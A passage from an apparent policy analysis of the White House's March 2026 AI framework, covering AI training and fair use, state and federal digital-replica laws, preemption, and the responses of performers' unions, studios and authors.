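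AB 1836, the other California law, requires consent for a replica of a dead person in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording, according to its text in AGORA's *California AB 1836* (2024). It has exceptions for news, satire, documentaries and some biographical works. Heirs have to register their claim with the state before they can recover damages for a use. An older part of the same statute, which AB 1836 kept, limits liability to acts in California that involve products, services or advertising. A studio could argue that a replica in a film involves none of these, although that reading would defeat much of the new law's purpose.

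Neither California law changed what a living singer could do about a stranger's clone. In *Midler*, the court found that California's publicity statute did not cover voice imitations. Midler won under judge-made law because the imitation of her well-known voice was used to sell a product. That law is harder to apply to a clone in a song that advertises nothing. In 2025 legislators considered SB 11, which would define voice and likeness in the publicity statute to include digital replicas, according to a California Assembly analysis.

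New York also expanded its protection for dead performers. Its earlier law covered a replica of a dead performer only in a fictional role in a scripted work or in a live musical performance, and only if the public was likely to think the use was authorized. A disclaimer in the credits and related advertisements avoided liability. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) removed the deception test and the disclaimer defense, and extended the law to audiovisual works and sound recordings generally. It also deleted an exclusion for soundalike recordings, the wording of which closely followed section 114(b) of the Copyright Act. But users are now liable only if they know that the performance is a replica and that the rights holder did not authorize it. The amendment took effect in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of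 Publicity Laws* (2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on synthetic performers in advertising on 11 December 2025. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation meant to look like a human performer but "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". The law therefore does not protect anyone's likeness. Advertisers who know that an advertisement contains a synthetic performer must disclose it conspicuously. The rule does not apply to audio advertisements, or to advertisements for films and games that use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself. McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the statute does not expressly let private parties sue. According to Neumann's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* (2026), the duty began on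 9 June 2026, so it was not yet in force when the framework appeared.

New York had also passed the Fashion Workers Act. 4As' *New York Governor Signs Bill Requiring Disclosure of AI-Generated Performers in Advertising* explains that the act requires a fashion model's express consent to the creation or use of an AI replica. Other states left larger gaps. Louisiana's replica law, for example, protects only living professional performers. None of the laws in the table bars a company from training an AI model on a performer's recordings. They regulate the replica that may result, the contract that permits it, or the tool that makes it.

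### The Take It Down Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became law on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people online without their consent. It covers both real images and "digital forgeries", meaning computer-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, that the person had not voluntarily exposed in public what the image shows, and that what it shows is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

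The act requires covered platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty. Congress gave platforms a year to set up the process, so in March 2026 they had about two months left.

The Take It Down Act may cover most deepfake videos, because most are sexually explicit. The company Home Security Heroes estimated in 2023 that 98% of deepfake videos online were sexually explicit and that 99% of the people in them were women. That estimate predates the video generators of 2025 and does not count audio. The act covers only intimate visual depictions, so it does not help a singer whose cloned voice appears in a song or an actor who appears fully clothed in a deepfake advertisement. It also does not cover a scam call in a relative's voice. The act contains no general right to control or license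 a replica, so it could not serve as the federal law that the Copyright Office had recommended.

### Protection by contract

Actors had won some protection against replicas by contract before Tennessee and California passed their 2024 laws. SAG-AFTRA went on strike against the film and television studios in July 2023, and its members ratified a new agreement that December. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, AI was one of the main issues in the strike, and many members considered it more important than wages.

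Under the agreement, a studio that makes a replica with the actor's participation, for example by scanning the actor on set, must get consent based on a reasonably specific description of the intended use. It must then generally pay for the days the actor would have worked. A studio that builds a replica from existing material, without employing the actor on the production, must get consent and negotiate a fee. The agreement makes an exception for uses that the First Amendment protects, including satire and biographical works. Studios must also notify the union and bargain over payment before casting a synthetic performer in a human role that an actor would otherwise have played.

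California's contract law uses the same test of a "reasonably specific description", which gives people without a union contract some of the same protection. Voice actors and recording artists obtained similar terms through two SAG-AFTRA agreements that require consent and compensation. The union signed one with Replica Studios in January 2024, covering digital voices in video games, and its members ratified the other, with major record labels, that April. Video game performers struck over AI in July 2024 and ratified a new contract a year later.

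The agreement's consent rules bind only the parties that signed it. During the 2023 ratification vote, someone circulated a fake video of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, urging members to reject the deal, which he strongly supported. The rules were no use against whoever made the video, who was unlikely to be a signatory studio.

### Tilly Norwood and Sora 2

Two events in autumn 2025 made these limits more visible. In September, Eline Van der Velden, an actor and producer, presented an AI-generated character called Tilly Norwood at an industry event in Zurich and said talent agencies were interested in representing it. SAG-AFTRA responded that Tilly Norwood was "not an actor" but a computer-generated character trained on the work of many performers without permission or pay. Van der Velden described the character as a creative work, not a replacement for a human being.

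The union objected to Tilly Norwood mainly over jobs and training, which replica laws do not address. If the character does not resemble any particular actor, nobody's likeness has been taken, and the Copyright Office's proposed right would not apply. The 2023 contract would require a studio to bargain before using such a character in place of an actor, and New York's advertising law would later require disclosure in a commercial, but neither would prohibit its use. Tilly Norwood increased public support for protecting performers, but it is weak evidence for a digital replica statute in particular.

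OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an app for sharing the results. OpenAI required living people to opt in before others could use their likeness, but users still made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. Cranston took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. On 20 October, OpenAI, Cranston, the union and several talent agency groups issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

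OpenAI had been more permissive about depictions of dead people. Users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and in mid-October the company paused depictions of King at his estate's request. It then let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask it to block those figures' likenesses. This complicates the Copyright Office's view that a federal right need not continue after death, though free speech arguments are also strong for depictions of King because of his historical importance.

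In both cases OpenAI changed its product within weeks, faster than a lawsuit would have worked. But Cranston was famous and had a union's support, and the company could revise its policy again. An unknown actor in the same position would have depended on OpenAI's complaints process and on whichever state's law applied. In the joint statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the company's support for a federal bill, the NO FAKES Act.

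### The NO FAKES Act before 2026

Senators Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar and Thom Tillis had published a discussion draft of that bill in October 2023. As the U.S. Copyright Office describes it, the draft gave every individual a right to authorize replicas of their voice or likeness, lasting until 70 years after death. It made people liable for producing or distributing an unauthorized replica, offered online services no safe harbor and left state laws in place. In January 2024 House members introduced a separate bill, the No AI FRAUD Act, which also targeted services designed to clone particular people. The senators introduced NO FAKES on 31 July 2024, the day the Copyright Office released its study, with a new provision protecting platforms that took replicas down after notice. That version also overrode some state law, which the Office had advised against. A House companion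 followed in September, but both bills lapsed when that Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced the act in both chambers on 9 April 2025, this time with support from YouTube as well as OpenAI, the record labels and SAG-AFTRA. Neither chamber had voted on it when the White House published the framework.

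## What the framework of 20 March 2026 says

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) fills three pages after its title page and makes a little over thirty recommendations in seven sections. Section III, "Respecting Intellectual Property Rights and Supporting Creators", has an opening sentence and four recommendations on AI training, licensing, digital replicas and continued monitoring by Congress. Section VII, on preempting state AI laws, matters to performers because most protection against replicas comes from the states. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes the document as a non-binding list with no directives for the executive branch. The framework defines none of its terms, so its meaning depends heavily on how readers interpret a few words.

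### Infringing outputs

Section III opens with the goal of protecting creators, publishers and innovators from AI outputs that "infringe their protected content", without harming lawful innovation or free expression. It does not mention in that sentence the copies that developers make for training, which were the subject of *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

None of the four recommendations proposes a specific measure against infringing outputs. Congress may not need one, since an AI song that closely copies one of the singer's tracks probably infringes copyright already. But many creators worry about outputs that don't infringe copyright. The AI-written romances in Judge Chhabria's discussion of market dilution compete with human authors' books without copying their text, so they fall outside the stated goal. A new song in the singer's cloned voice also falls outside it, because copyright does not protect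 a voice.

### AI training

The recommendation on training contains three statements, which summaries often merge. The administration believes that AI training on copyrighted works "does not violate copyright laws". It acknowledges contrary arguments and "supports allowing the Courts to resolve this issue". It also asks Congress not to do anything that would affect how courts decide whether such training is fair use.

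Trump had expressed much the same belief in his July 2025 speech. *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the framework as the first official government publication to affirm it. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, called the White House's stance simpler than the Copyright Office's. The Office had been most doubtful about companies that use pirated works to make competing content, and the White House made no exception for them.

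The text supports reading "training" as either training alone or all the copying that leads up to a model, including the way a company gets its copies. Judge Alsup separated the two when he found that Anthropic's training was fair use but its pirated library was not. The administration's belief is compatible with his whole ruling under the narrower reading, but under the broader one the administration was disagreeing with him about the library.

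The White House also gave no legal reason for its belief. It did not say that training passes the fair use test or discuss any of the four factors, so it gave judges a conclusion but no argument to adopt. The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *White House AI Policy Framework Says AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (2026) reported the administration's position that training does not violate copyright law and "is consistent with fair use". The fair use part is a natural inference, because the request to Congress mentions fair use.

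Leaving the issue to the courts may not produce a single answer. Fair use depends on the particular use, and the two judges who ruled in June 2025 reached the same result for different reasons. An appeals court's ruling binds only the courts below it. Even a Supreme Court decision about one company's language model might not settle a case about a music generator trained on recordings.

The request for restraint is addressed only to Congress, and nothing in the recommendation commits the executive branch to silence. The Justice Department can file a statement of interest, a brief giving a court the government's view of a case to which it is not a party, though the judge still decides. The department later argued for its view in the litigation against OpenAI. The administration took a side in the same sentence in which it said it "supports allowing the Courts to resolve this issue," although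 an author could fairly argue from that phrase alone that it ought to stay neutral. The arrangement is lopsided because only Congress is supposed to hold back, even though Congress wrote the fair use statute and can change it.

The framework is less clear about what Congress should refrain from doing. A bill that declared training lawful or unlawful would go against the request, but a bill that required developers to disclose their training data is a harder case. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework* noted that some members of Congress were pushing for such transparency. Disclosure would leave the fair use test unchanged, but it would help copyright owners find out whether a company had used their works and gather evidence for a lawsuit. The White House objected to "any actions that would impact" the courts' decision, which is broad enough to include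 disclosure. But the courts are deciding whether training is fair use, and a disclosure rule does not answer that, so the narrower reading, which allows such a rule, is better. An opponent of a transparency bill could still quote the broad wording.

The request also disappoints AI companies that want Congress to settle the matter in their favor. Kraus suggested that the framework's biggest threat to the industry might be its refusal to approve training by statute. He inferred that the White House expected the courts to treat developers better than any bill that could pass. The June 2025 rulings partly support that expectation, since both companies won on training, but Chhabria warned in his opinion that others would lose.

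The White House set no end date for its request. Cooper and colleagues understood it to last while litigation is ongoing. That interpretation is sensible, but new lawsuits could keep the issue in court for many years, and the White House did not say which ruling would be enough to end the request.

### Licensing without a duty to license

The White House suggested that Congress "consider enabling" licensing frameworks or "collective rights systems", through which rights holders could jointly negotiate payment from AI companies without antitrust liability. Antitrust law normally bars competitors from agreeing on prices, so authors or publishers who bargain as a group take a legal risk. Such a law might have helped Meta in 2023, when it found no organization that could license authors' training rights collectively.

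The framework attaches one condition, which is that the legislation should not address "when or whether such licensing is required". Under that condition, Congress could let a group of novelists make Meta a joint offer, but it could not require Meta to accept or declare that Meta needs a license. The condition also seems to exclude a statutory license with a fee set by law, because Congress would have to specify which uses require payment.

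Sullivan & Cromwell's *Trump Administration Releases National Policy Framework on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarized the proposal as "voluntary licensing". The White House did not use the word "voluntary", which is slightly misleading. If a court rules that a company's training is not fair use, the company needs permission to continue. The proposed legislation would not change that, because it would not address whether a license is required.

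How much bargaining power a licensing group has would therefore depend on how the courts rule on fair use. If training is fair use, a company with lawful copies can reject the group's offer and train on those copies anyway. The group could still sell access to unpublished archives or well-organized files, or a promise not to sue. If training is not fair use, a group that controls a large share of the books or recordings a company wants could demand a high price. The antitrust exemption would therefore help creators most if the courts rejected the administration's view that training does not violate copyright law.

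The licensing proposal is also in tension with the request to leave fair use alone. If Congress made collective licensing easier, copyright owners could cite the new market as evidence of lost licensing fees, which the Copyright Office counts as harm under the fourth fair use factor. The law would then affect fair use decisions. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training, so this would not happen in their courts unless an appeals court overruled them, but other judges are free to side with the Office. Congress could tell courts not to draw conclusions from the new licenses, but that would also be an instruction about fair use.

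### Continued monitoring

In the last recommendation of Section III, the White House asked Congress to keep watching copyright precedents and enforcement, and then to evaluate whether "novel AI considerations" require further action "to fill potential gaps or provide additional protections for content creators".

Kraus read this recommendation as a contingency plan in case developers lose in court, and suggested that filling gaps "may be a euphemism for weakening creators' leverage". IPO took it to be about whether creators need more protection. The wording slightly favors IPO's reading, because creators are the only beneficiaries it mentions. But the word "or" separates the gaps from the protections, so a gap could also be a missing protection for AI companies. The recommendation doesn't commit the White House to either aim, and a member of Congress could cite it as easily to overturn a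 ruling against developers as to help authors.

### The digital replica proposal

The White House suggested that Congress "consider establishing" a federal framework to protect people from certain uses of AI-generated digital replicas. Kraus pointed out that the licensing and replica proposals are the only two in the document that Congress "should consider". The others tell Congress what it should or should not do. For instance, Congress "should establish" age checks for AI services that minors are likely to use and "should preempt" burdensome state laws. The replica proposal is weaker than these, and its details limit it further.

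**Covered uses.** The proposed law would apply to the "unauthorized distribution or commercial use" of a replica. Either is enough, so the law would cover a fan who posts a song in a singer's cloned voice without earning anything. Many state publicity laws do not cover this. The proposed law would also cover a business that makes money from a replica without releasing it to the public.

The framework would not cover making a replica and keeping it private. The Copyright Office had also wanted liability to begin with distribution, while the 2023 draft of the NO FAKES Act would have covered making the replica. The narrower rule makes sense for someone experimenting at home, but it is less satisfactory for an actor whose studio scans them and stores the scan for years. The actor could argue that keeping the scan for future films is already a commercial use, but the studio could reply that it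 has not used the scan yet.

The proposal also does not mention companies that supply cloning tools. If a user makes and posts a clone of the singer, the user has distributed the replica, but it is unclear whether the law would cover anything the toolmaker did. A company that trains a voice model on her recordings has not necessarily produced a replica. The proposal would not cover a synthetic performer such as Tilly Norwood if it does not imitate a particular person.

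A scam call in a cloned voice is another doubtful case, because the caller plays the replica to one victim and may not be "distributing" it. In Section II, the White House separately asked Congress to "augment" law enforcement efforts against AI impersonation scams aimed at seniors and other vulnerable people, but did not explain what the extra efforts would be.

**What counts as a replica.** The proposal covers only "AI-generated" replicas, so it would not have helped Bette Midler, whose imitator was human. But it extends beyond voice and likeness to "other identifiable attributes", which the White House did not define. These might include a distinctive way of moving. If the phrase covered anything that calls a person to mind, it could include something like the robot that evoked Vanna White, which the Copyright Office had wanted to leave out. The word "replicas" suggests closer imitation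 than that.

**Exceptions.** Under the framework, Congress should provide "clear exceptions" for news reporting, satire, parody and other expressive works that the First Amendment protects. CSET warned that it may be hard to distinguish these uses from unlawful ones. "Other expressive works" is the most difficult category because it includes songs and films. If every song with some First Amendment protection is exempt, a new song in the singer's cloned voice may be exempt too, and the law would do little for her outside advertising. If the exception applies only where the First Amendment forbids liability, she keeps a claim, but courts will have to find the boundary case by case, so the exception would hardly be clear. The White House more likely meant the second reading, because the first would defeat much of the purpose of a replica law.

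Tennessee tried to solve this problem with a longer list of exemptions. The ELVIS Act, formally the Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), exempts scholarship and fleeting uses, among others. It also exempts films that portray people as themselves, unless the film is intended to give, and does give, the false impression of an authentic recording. But these exemptions also apply only to the extent that the First Amendment protects the use, so a filmmaker in Tennessee faces the same uncertainty.

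The White House also wanted Congress to stop people from using the law "to stifle free speech online". The obvious risk is that if platforms can avoid liability by removing replicas after notice, a politician could send a notice about a satirical video, and the platform would have good reason to remove it without looking closely. Congress could penalize false notices or let users contest them. The White House did not propose a method or mention takedown notices.

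The White House also did not say whether protection should continue after death, how long it should last, whether a performer could sign the right away, or who could sue and for how much. Both Kraus and Cooper et al. saw a resemblance to the NO FAKES Act, which has provisions on many of these matters. But the White House did not endorse that bill in the framework, although it named and praised the Take It Down Act in Section I.

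### Whether state replica laws would survive Section VII

In Section VII, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to create a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would keep their power to enforce laws "of general applicability" against AI developers and users, including laws to protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They would also keep their zoning laws for AI infrastructure and their rules for government use of AI.

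The White House also said that states should not be allowed to regulate AI development, unduly burden people's use of AI for activities that would be "lawful if performed without AI", or penalize developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully.

Replica laws do not appear on either list. In Section I, the White House told Congress not to preempt generally applicable state laws that protect children. CSET noted that Section III has no such protection for state laws on deepfakes and identity, and suggested that the administration may have included the replica proposal partly to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The White House had also left publicity laws off the list of exemptions in Executive Order 14365. Until Congress passes a law, companies must still comply with state restrictions on digital replicas, as Kilpatrick's *Big Headlines, Modest Impact* advised.

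The ELVIS Act, which has separate rules on advertising, public release and cloning tools, is a good test case for what would happen if Congress enacted Section VII.

#### Is the ELVIS Act generally applicable?

The best argument for the act's survival is that its text never mentions AI. The act amended a 1984 statute on personal rights and gives everyone a property right in their voice "in any medium in any manner". It does not distinguish between methods of simulating a voice, and its rule on tools covers any "technology, service, or device". On this reading, Tennessee has a general law about people's identities that applies to AI much as its fraud laws do.

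However, Tennessee passed the act because of AI. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, a commentary for the research group LawAI, used the act as an example of a law whose text does not single out AI but whose purpose clearly concerns it. He found no case law showing how a court would classify such a law, and expected courts to disagree.

Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* explains part of the difficulty. The phrase has no history in preemption statutes and may come from religious freedom cases, where courts ask whether a law singles out religious conduct. The answer can depend on how one describes the law. For example, a state rule that requires bias audits for automated hiring tools is general if judged by the ban on discrimination behind it, but specific to AI if judged by its text. The ELVIS Act has the opposite problem because its general text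 serves a specific purpose. A court that starts from the words Congress and Tennessee enacted would probably find that the Act is not preempted.

The examples in Section VII help Tennessee's act only modestly. A replica that tricks listeners into buying something may involve fraud or harm to consumers, but the act, whose main purpose is to protect the person imitated, also applies to an openly labeled clone that deceives nobody. Kraus also found the reference to "particular laws" hard to interpret. The phrase could save laws written specifically for AI if they protect consumers, or only broader laws that affect AI incidentally.

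An earlier attempt at preemption shows how such an exception can fail. In June 2025, the Senate was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee feared it would block the ELVIS Act, while Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, said it would not, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). A few days later, the two senators agreed on new text that listed laws on name, likeness, voice and image as examples of generally applicable laws, but protected them only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

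In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that the ELVIS Act would probably fail that test, because almost all of its burden falls on AI companies. The privacy group EPIC (2025) also thought that states might still be unable to enforce such laws. Congress then dropped the moratorium. In 2025 the burden test applied to the exception itself, whereas the exception for general laws in Section VII of the framework has no such condition, which makes Tennessee's position somewhat better. But unlike the 2025 text, the framework does not name voice and likeness laws.

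#### Would the same imitation be lawful without AI?

Even a general law might conflict with the rule about activities that are lawful without AI. Tennessee could answer that imitating someone's voice without permission is unlawful by any method. Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds* suggested that the act's definition of a voice may extend to human imitators, even cover bands. If it does, the act restricts AI users and human impersonators alike, and the rule does not apply.

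An AI company would reply that human soundalikes are common and usually lawful. Copyright law allows a new recording that imitates an old one, and tribute singers perform openly. A Tennessee court might well read the act to exclude them, since legislators did not pass it to stop tribute singers and punishing them would raise free speech problems. The same song would then be lawful if a person sang it but unlawful if a model generated it. Applying the act more strictly to human imitators would make it safer from this kind of preemption but harder to defend under the First Amendment.

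The rule forbids only undue burdens, so Tennessee could also argue that a lawsuit against someone who knowingly used a voice without permission is a reasonable burden. Just Security traced the term "undue burden" to a constitutional test in which courts weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. The White House's version refers to burdens on AI but does not specify what to weigh them against. If Congress copied that wording, courts would have to decide whether protecting singers can justify a burden.

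#### Advertisements, songs and tools

A preemption statute could affect some of the act's rules more than others. The advertising rule is the safest. Midler won her case over a human imitation in an advertisement decades before modern AI, so liability for such imitations is hard to present as a special burden on AI. The rule on making a voice available to the public is much less certain to survive, because it covers a cloned song with no advertising. This rule gives the singer her better claim in Tennessee, and both of the disputes above affect it.

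The rule on tools is the most exposed, because the White House also wanted to protect developers from liability for other people's conduct. A company that offers a model of the singer's voice would blame any wrong on the user who released a song with it. Tennessee would reply that the company is liable for its own decision to distribute a tool made mainly to imitate her, knowing that she had not agreed, even if nobody ever uses it. That reply is strong because the act requires both the purpose and the knowledge, but it would fail if Congress wrote the protection broadly. Cooper and colleagues compared the proposal to the federal laws that shield gun manufacturers and social media platforms. The company might also argue that the rule regulates AI development, but the act restricts distributing the tool, not building it.

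Several other state laws are more vulnerable than Tennessee's because they apply specifically to digital replicas or synthetic performers. New York places a burden on AI alone by requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic performers but not human actors. Its best defense would be that disclosure protects consumers. In California, a studio can cast an actor to play a dead star without the heirs' consent, but may need their consent to use a digital replica of the star in the same film. The state could argue that creating a realistic replica is a different activity from acting, but it could not easily argue that the law is generally applicable. Older publicity laws that don't mention computers have the best chance of surviving.

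#### Preemption with or without a federal replica law

The framework does not make preemption conditional on a federal replica law. If Congress preempted state laws but only considered protecting voices and likenesses, the singer could lose her Tennessee claim over a cloned song and have no federal claim to replace it. If Congress also passed a replica law, it would still have to decide whether states could give her more protection than the federal law. The Copyright Office had recommended letting them do so. The White House did not address this for replicas, but its general preference for one standard over "fifty discordant ones" suggests it would disagree.

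Draft bills in Congress differed on how much state law to preempt. Blackburn released a discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days before the framework. It would "largely" preempt state laws on digital replicas but spare generally applicable law, according to the National Law Review. A House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan was much narrower. It would preempt only state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, and only for three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. It would expressly spare general laws, common-law claims and laws on the use or deployment of AI. The ELVIS Act would probably survive under that draft even if a court considered it an AI law, because it regulates what people do with replicas and the tools that make them.

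ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) says broad preemption may be the least achievable part of the framework because many members of Congress remain loyal to their states. According to Law360's *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described preemption as a give-and-take that needs exceptions. The article gives child safety and state procurement as examples but does not mention replicas.

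By June 2026 the White House was negotiating with Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the package under discussion would combine preemption of some state AI laws with the NO FAKES Act, a children's online safety bill, and age verification. Blackburn's spokesperson said the package was not "blanket pre-emption". A deal on those terms would remove the risk that performers lose state protection without gaining a federal right. Whether Tennessee could keep its stronger rules would then depend on how the package treated state replica laws.

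## How creators, studios and technology groups responded

Within a week of the framework's publication, the main actors' union, the film studios' association and a leading copyright lobby had all welcomed it. They praised the decision to leave the legality of AI training on copyrighted works to judges and the suggestion of a federal law on digital replicas. They passed over the White House's statement to Congress that it believes such training is lawful, a view the copyright industries generally dispute. Authors, several labor unions and a privacy group were more critical.

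### SAG-AFTRA's statement of 26 March

SAG-AFTRA responded six days after the framework was published. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*, the union welcomed the framework and its recognition that American leadership in AI "must go hand in hand with strong protections for human creativity". It said its members' performances, voices and likenesses are "not raw material to be used without consent".

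The union agreed that courts should settle disputes over training "without the need for new legislation". It did not adopt the administration's belief that training is lawful, but its wording was broader than the White House's request. The White House asked Congress not to do anything that would affect how judges decide whether training is fair use. Taken literally, the union's wording rules out any new statute on training disputes.

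The union also appreciated the idea that "workers must share in the benefits of AI". In Section VI, the White House wrote that American workers "must benefit from AI-driven growth". The recommendations that follow cover skills training, studies of how AI changes particular tasks, and support for land-grant institutions. None deals with pay or bargaining, so the union raised both itself. It wanted free-market licensing to continue, and it wanted to remain able to bargain for "appropriate licensing terms and fair revenue shares".

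Actors need that addition because they rarely own the films they appear in. The White House suggested an antitrust exemption for "rights holders" who negotiate with AI companies, and in film the rights holder is usually the studio. If a studio licenses its catalog for training, the actors receive a share only if their contracts give them one.

SAG-AFTRA ended its statement by saying it would "strongly support the framework's call for Congress to pass federal legislation" against the abuse of digital replicas, with safeguards for free speech, and it urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act quickly. This made the proposal sound firmer than it was, because the White House had only asked Congress to "consider" a replica law and had not endorsed that bill. The union had good reason to present the president as an ally, since it had campaigned for the bill for years. In its magazine that spring,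 it told members that everyone should own and control their voice and likeness.

The words "strongly support" therefore applied to one recommendation out of more than thirty, but TheWrap applied them to the whole framework in its headline and opening sentence. Fox News also reported a statement in support of the framework, and *What the White House AI content licensing plan means for creators*, from the content company Newstex, repeated the point. The union did welcome the framework as a whole, so these accounts have some basis. But in the passages that TheWrap quoted, the union took no position on overriding state AI laws, one of the framework's main aims.

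The statement is also hard to reconcile with the union's record on training transparency. In 2025 SAG-AFTRA sponsored AB 412, a California bill that would reveal more about which copyrighted works developers use to train generative models. The union has also endorsed the TRAIN Act, a federal bill that would let copyright owners subpoena developers for this information. Its support for these bills contradicts the statement if "without the need for new legislation" covers everything connected with training disputes.

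A more sensible reading of the union's statement is that judges should decide whether training is lawful, while legislators may help the parties find the evidence. A musician who cannot find out whether a company copied her recordings has little evidence to take to court, so a disclosure rule would support the union's preference for litigation. But the union did not state this distinction, and an opponent of the TRAIN Act could quote its statement against the bill.

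AB 412 conflicts more directly with the framework. The state bill would place duties on AI developers, and the White House wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. If Congress did so, a law like AB 412 would be an obvious candidate for preemption.

### Studios, music groups and publishers

The Motion Picture Association responded for the film studios on the day the framework was published. In *MPA Statement on White House’s National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), chairman Charles Rivkin commended the administration for acknowledging disagreement over unauthorized training and for treating the courts as the proper place to resolve it. He noted that the Supreme Court requires a "nuanced, case-by-case analysis" of fair use and has rejected bright-line rules. He also welcomed the support for free-market licensing, backed a replica law with clear exceptions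 for protected speech, and urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act.

SAG-AFTRA later made almost the same points in the same order and added the passage on workers and bargaining. The union was negotiating a contract with the Hollywood studios at the time, but their interests in federal policy overlap. Both oppose strangers making replicas of film stars and want filmmakers to remain free to portray real people. The union wrote that control over replicas "cannot harm the freedom of expression our industry relies upon".

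The studios also have a practical reason to prefer case-by-case rulings. They own large film libraries that AI developers may want, but some also use AI in production, and Amazon, which develops its own models, owns one of the association's members. A statute that either banned or permitted all unlicensed training could hurt them in one of these roles.

The Copyright Alliance (2026) praised two documents that contradict each other on fair use. Its chief executive, Keith Kupferschmid, approved of the framework for leaving fair use to judges, since the Supreme Court considers bright-line rules inappropriate. In the same statement, he applauded the training provisions in Senator Blackburn's discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Those provisions would create a bright-line rule that unauthorized training is not fair use.

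Complete Music Update's *Copyright Alliance welcomes separate AI documents published by White House and Congress* (2026) poked fun at the Alliance's position but also explained it. The Alliance's members most want a statute declaring unlicensed training unlawful. They know that Trump and the people around him oppose one, so they would rather leave the question to the courts than have Congress pass an amendment that favors AI companies. That ranking of outcomes makes sense, although the position is inconsistent as a legal principle.

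The White House also knew that both sides would accept leaving fair use to the courts. In autumn 2025 it asked the public for comments on AI regulation. Whitford (2025), in *White House RFI responses reveal consensus on venue for AI fair use*, reported that groups with opposing views on training agreed that the courts should decide, although at least one wanted the administration to help establish precedents sooner. DMLA (2025), a trade body for companies that license images and other media, told the White House that courts were "best positioned" to apply fair use to generative AI. It added that many AI companies also saw no need to change copyright law, citing comments OpenAI had made to the Copyright Office. The warm reception in March is therefore weak evidence that creators had moved closer to the administration's view of training.

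The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy Awards, gave the music industry's most favorable account of the framework. In *White House Proposes New National Framework for AI*, it called the approach to training "a concession to creators" because they can still challenge unauthorized uses and help shape precedent. It also expected collective licensing to give creators new ways to earn money from training.

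The concession is real only in comparison with what the White House might have requested, such as a statute making all training fair use. Creators could already sue before the framework appeared, and the White House gave them no new right to do so. When the July 2025 AI Action Plan did not mention unlicensed training, the Recording Academy called the omission "a small yet meaningful victory", since some developers had wanted the administration to declare such training fair use. By March 2026 the administration had said in an official document that it believed training is lawful, so creators had lost ground on that point.

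News publishers were more guarded. Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, agreed that publishers' intellectual property needs respect but warned that "the devil is in the details". She asked for "strong, unambiguous guardrails" on transparency and accountability, neither of which the White House had recommended for training data.

### Authors and labor unions

The Authors Guild, which has more than 17,000 members (Authors Guild, 2025), wanted Congress to do what the framework advised against on AI training. In May 2026, its staff and several writers held twelve meetings with members of Congress, eight of them Democrats and four Republicans. According to the Guild's *Authors Go to Washington*, they asked for a law requiring developers to get consent before training on copyrighted works and to disclose what they had already used. They also supported the TRAIN Act and Blackburn's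 proposal to declare unauthorized training outside fair use. The Guild's account does not mention the framework.

One of the writers was Charles Graeber, a plaintiff in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. That case had already produced a $1.5 billion settlement, but Graeber still thought legislation was urgent, citing "a short window of time in which we can make laws". The novelist Adriana Trigiani asked for laws to stop the "theft of our intellectual property to train machines". The writers also told legislators that AI-generated books were already flooding the market and taking their sales. Judge Chhabria called this harm market dilution, and a consent law would spare authors from proving it in each case.

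Other creators were angrier. In *The Trump Administration Wants to Destroy You*, an editorial for a music website, Kringle presented the framework as part of a long campaign by Trump against the arts. The editorial is a polemic about the president's motives and doesn't help much in judging the recommendations, but it shows that the trade groups' cautious approval is a poor guide to what individual musicians think.

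Union leaders objected instead to the proposals to overturn state AI rules and speed up permits for data centers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026). Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, the federation to which SAG-AFTRA belongs, called for protection against surveillance, discrimination and automated firing. Bloomberg Government's *Punching In* contrasted her demands with the framework, which contains no protections against discrimination at work. SAG-AFTRA's statement was more favorable than the wider labor movement's response. Actors stood to gain a federal replica right, which most workers have less reason to value.

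### Technology companies and free-speech groups

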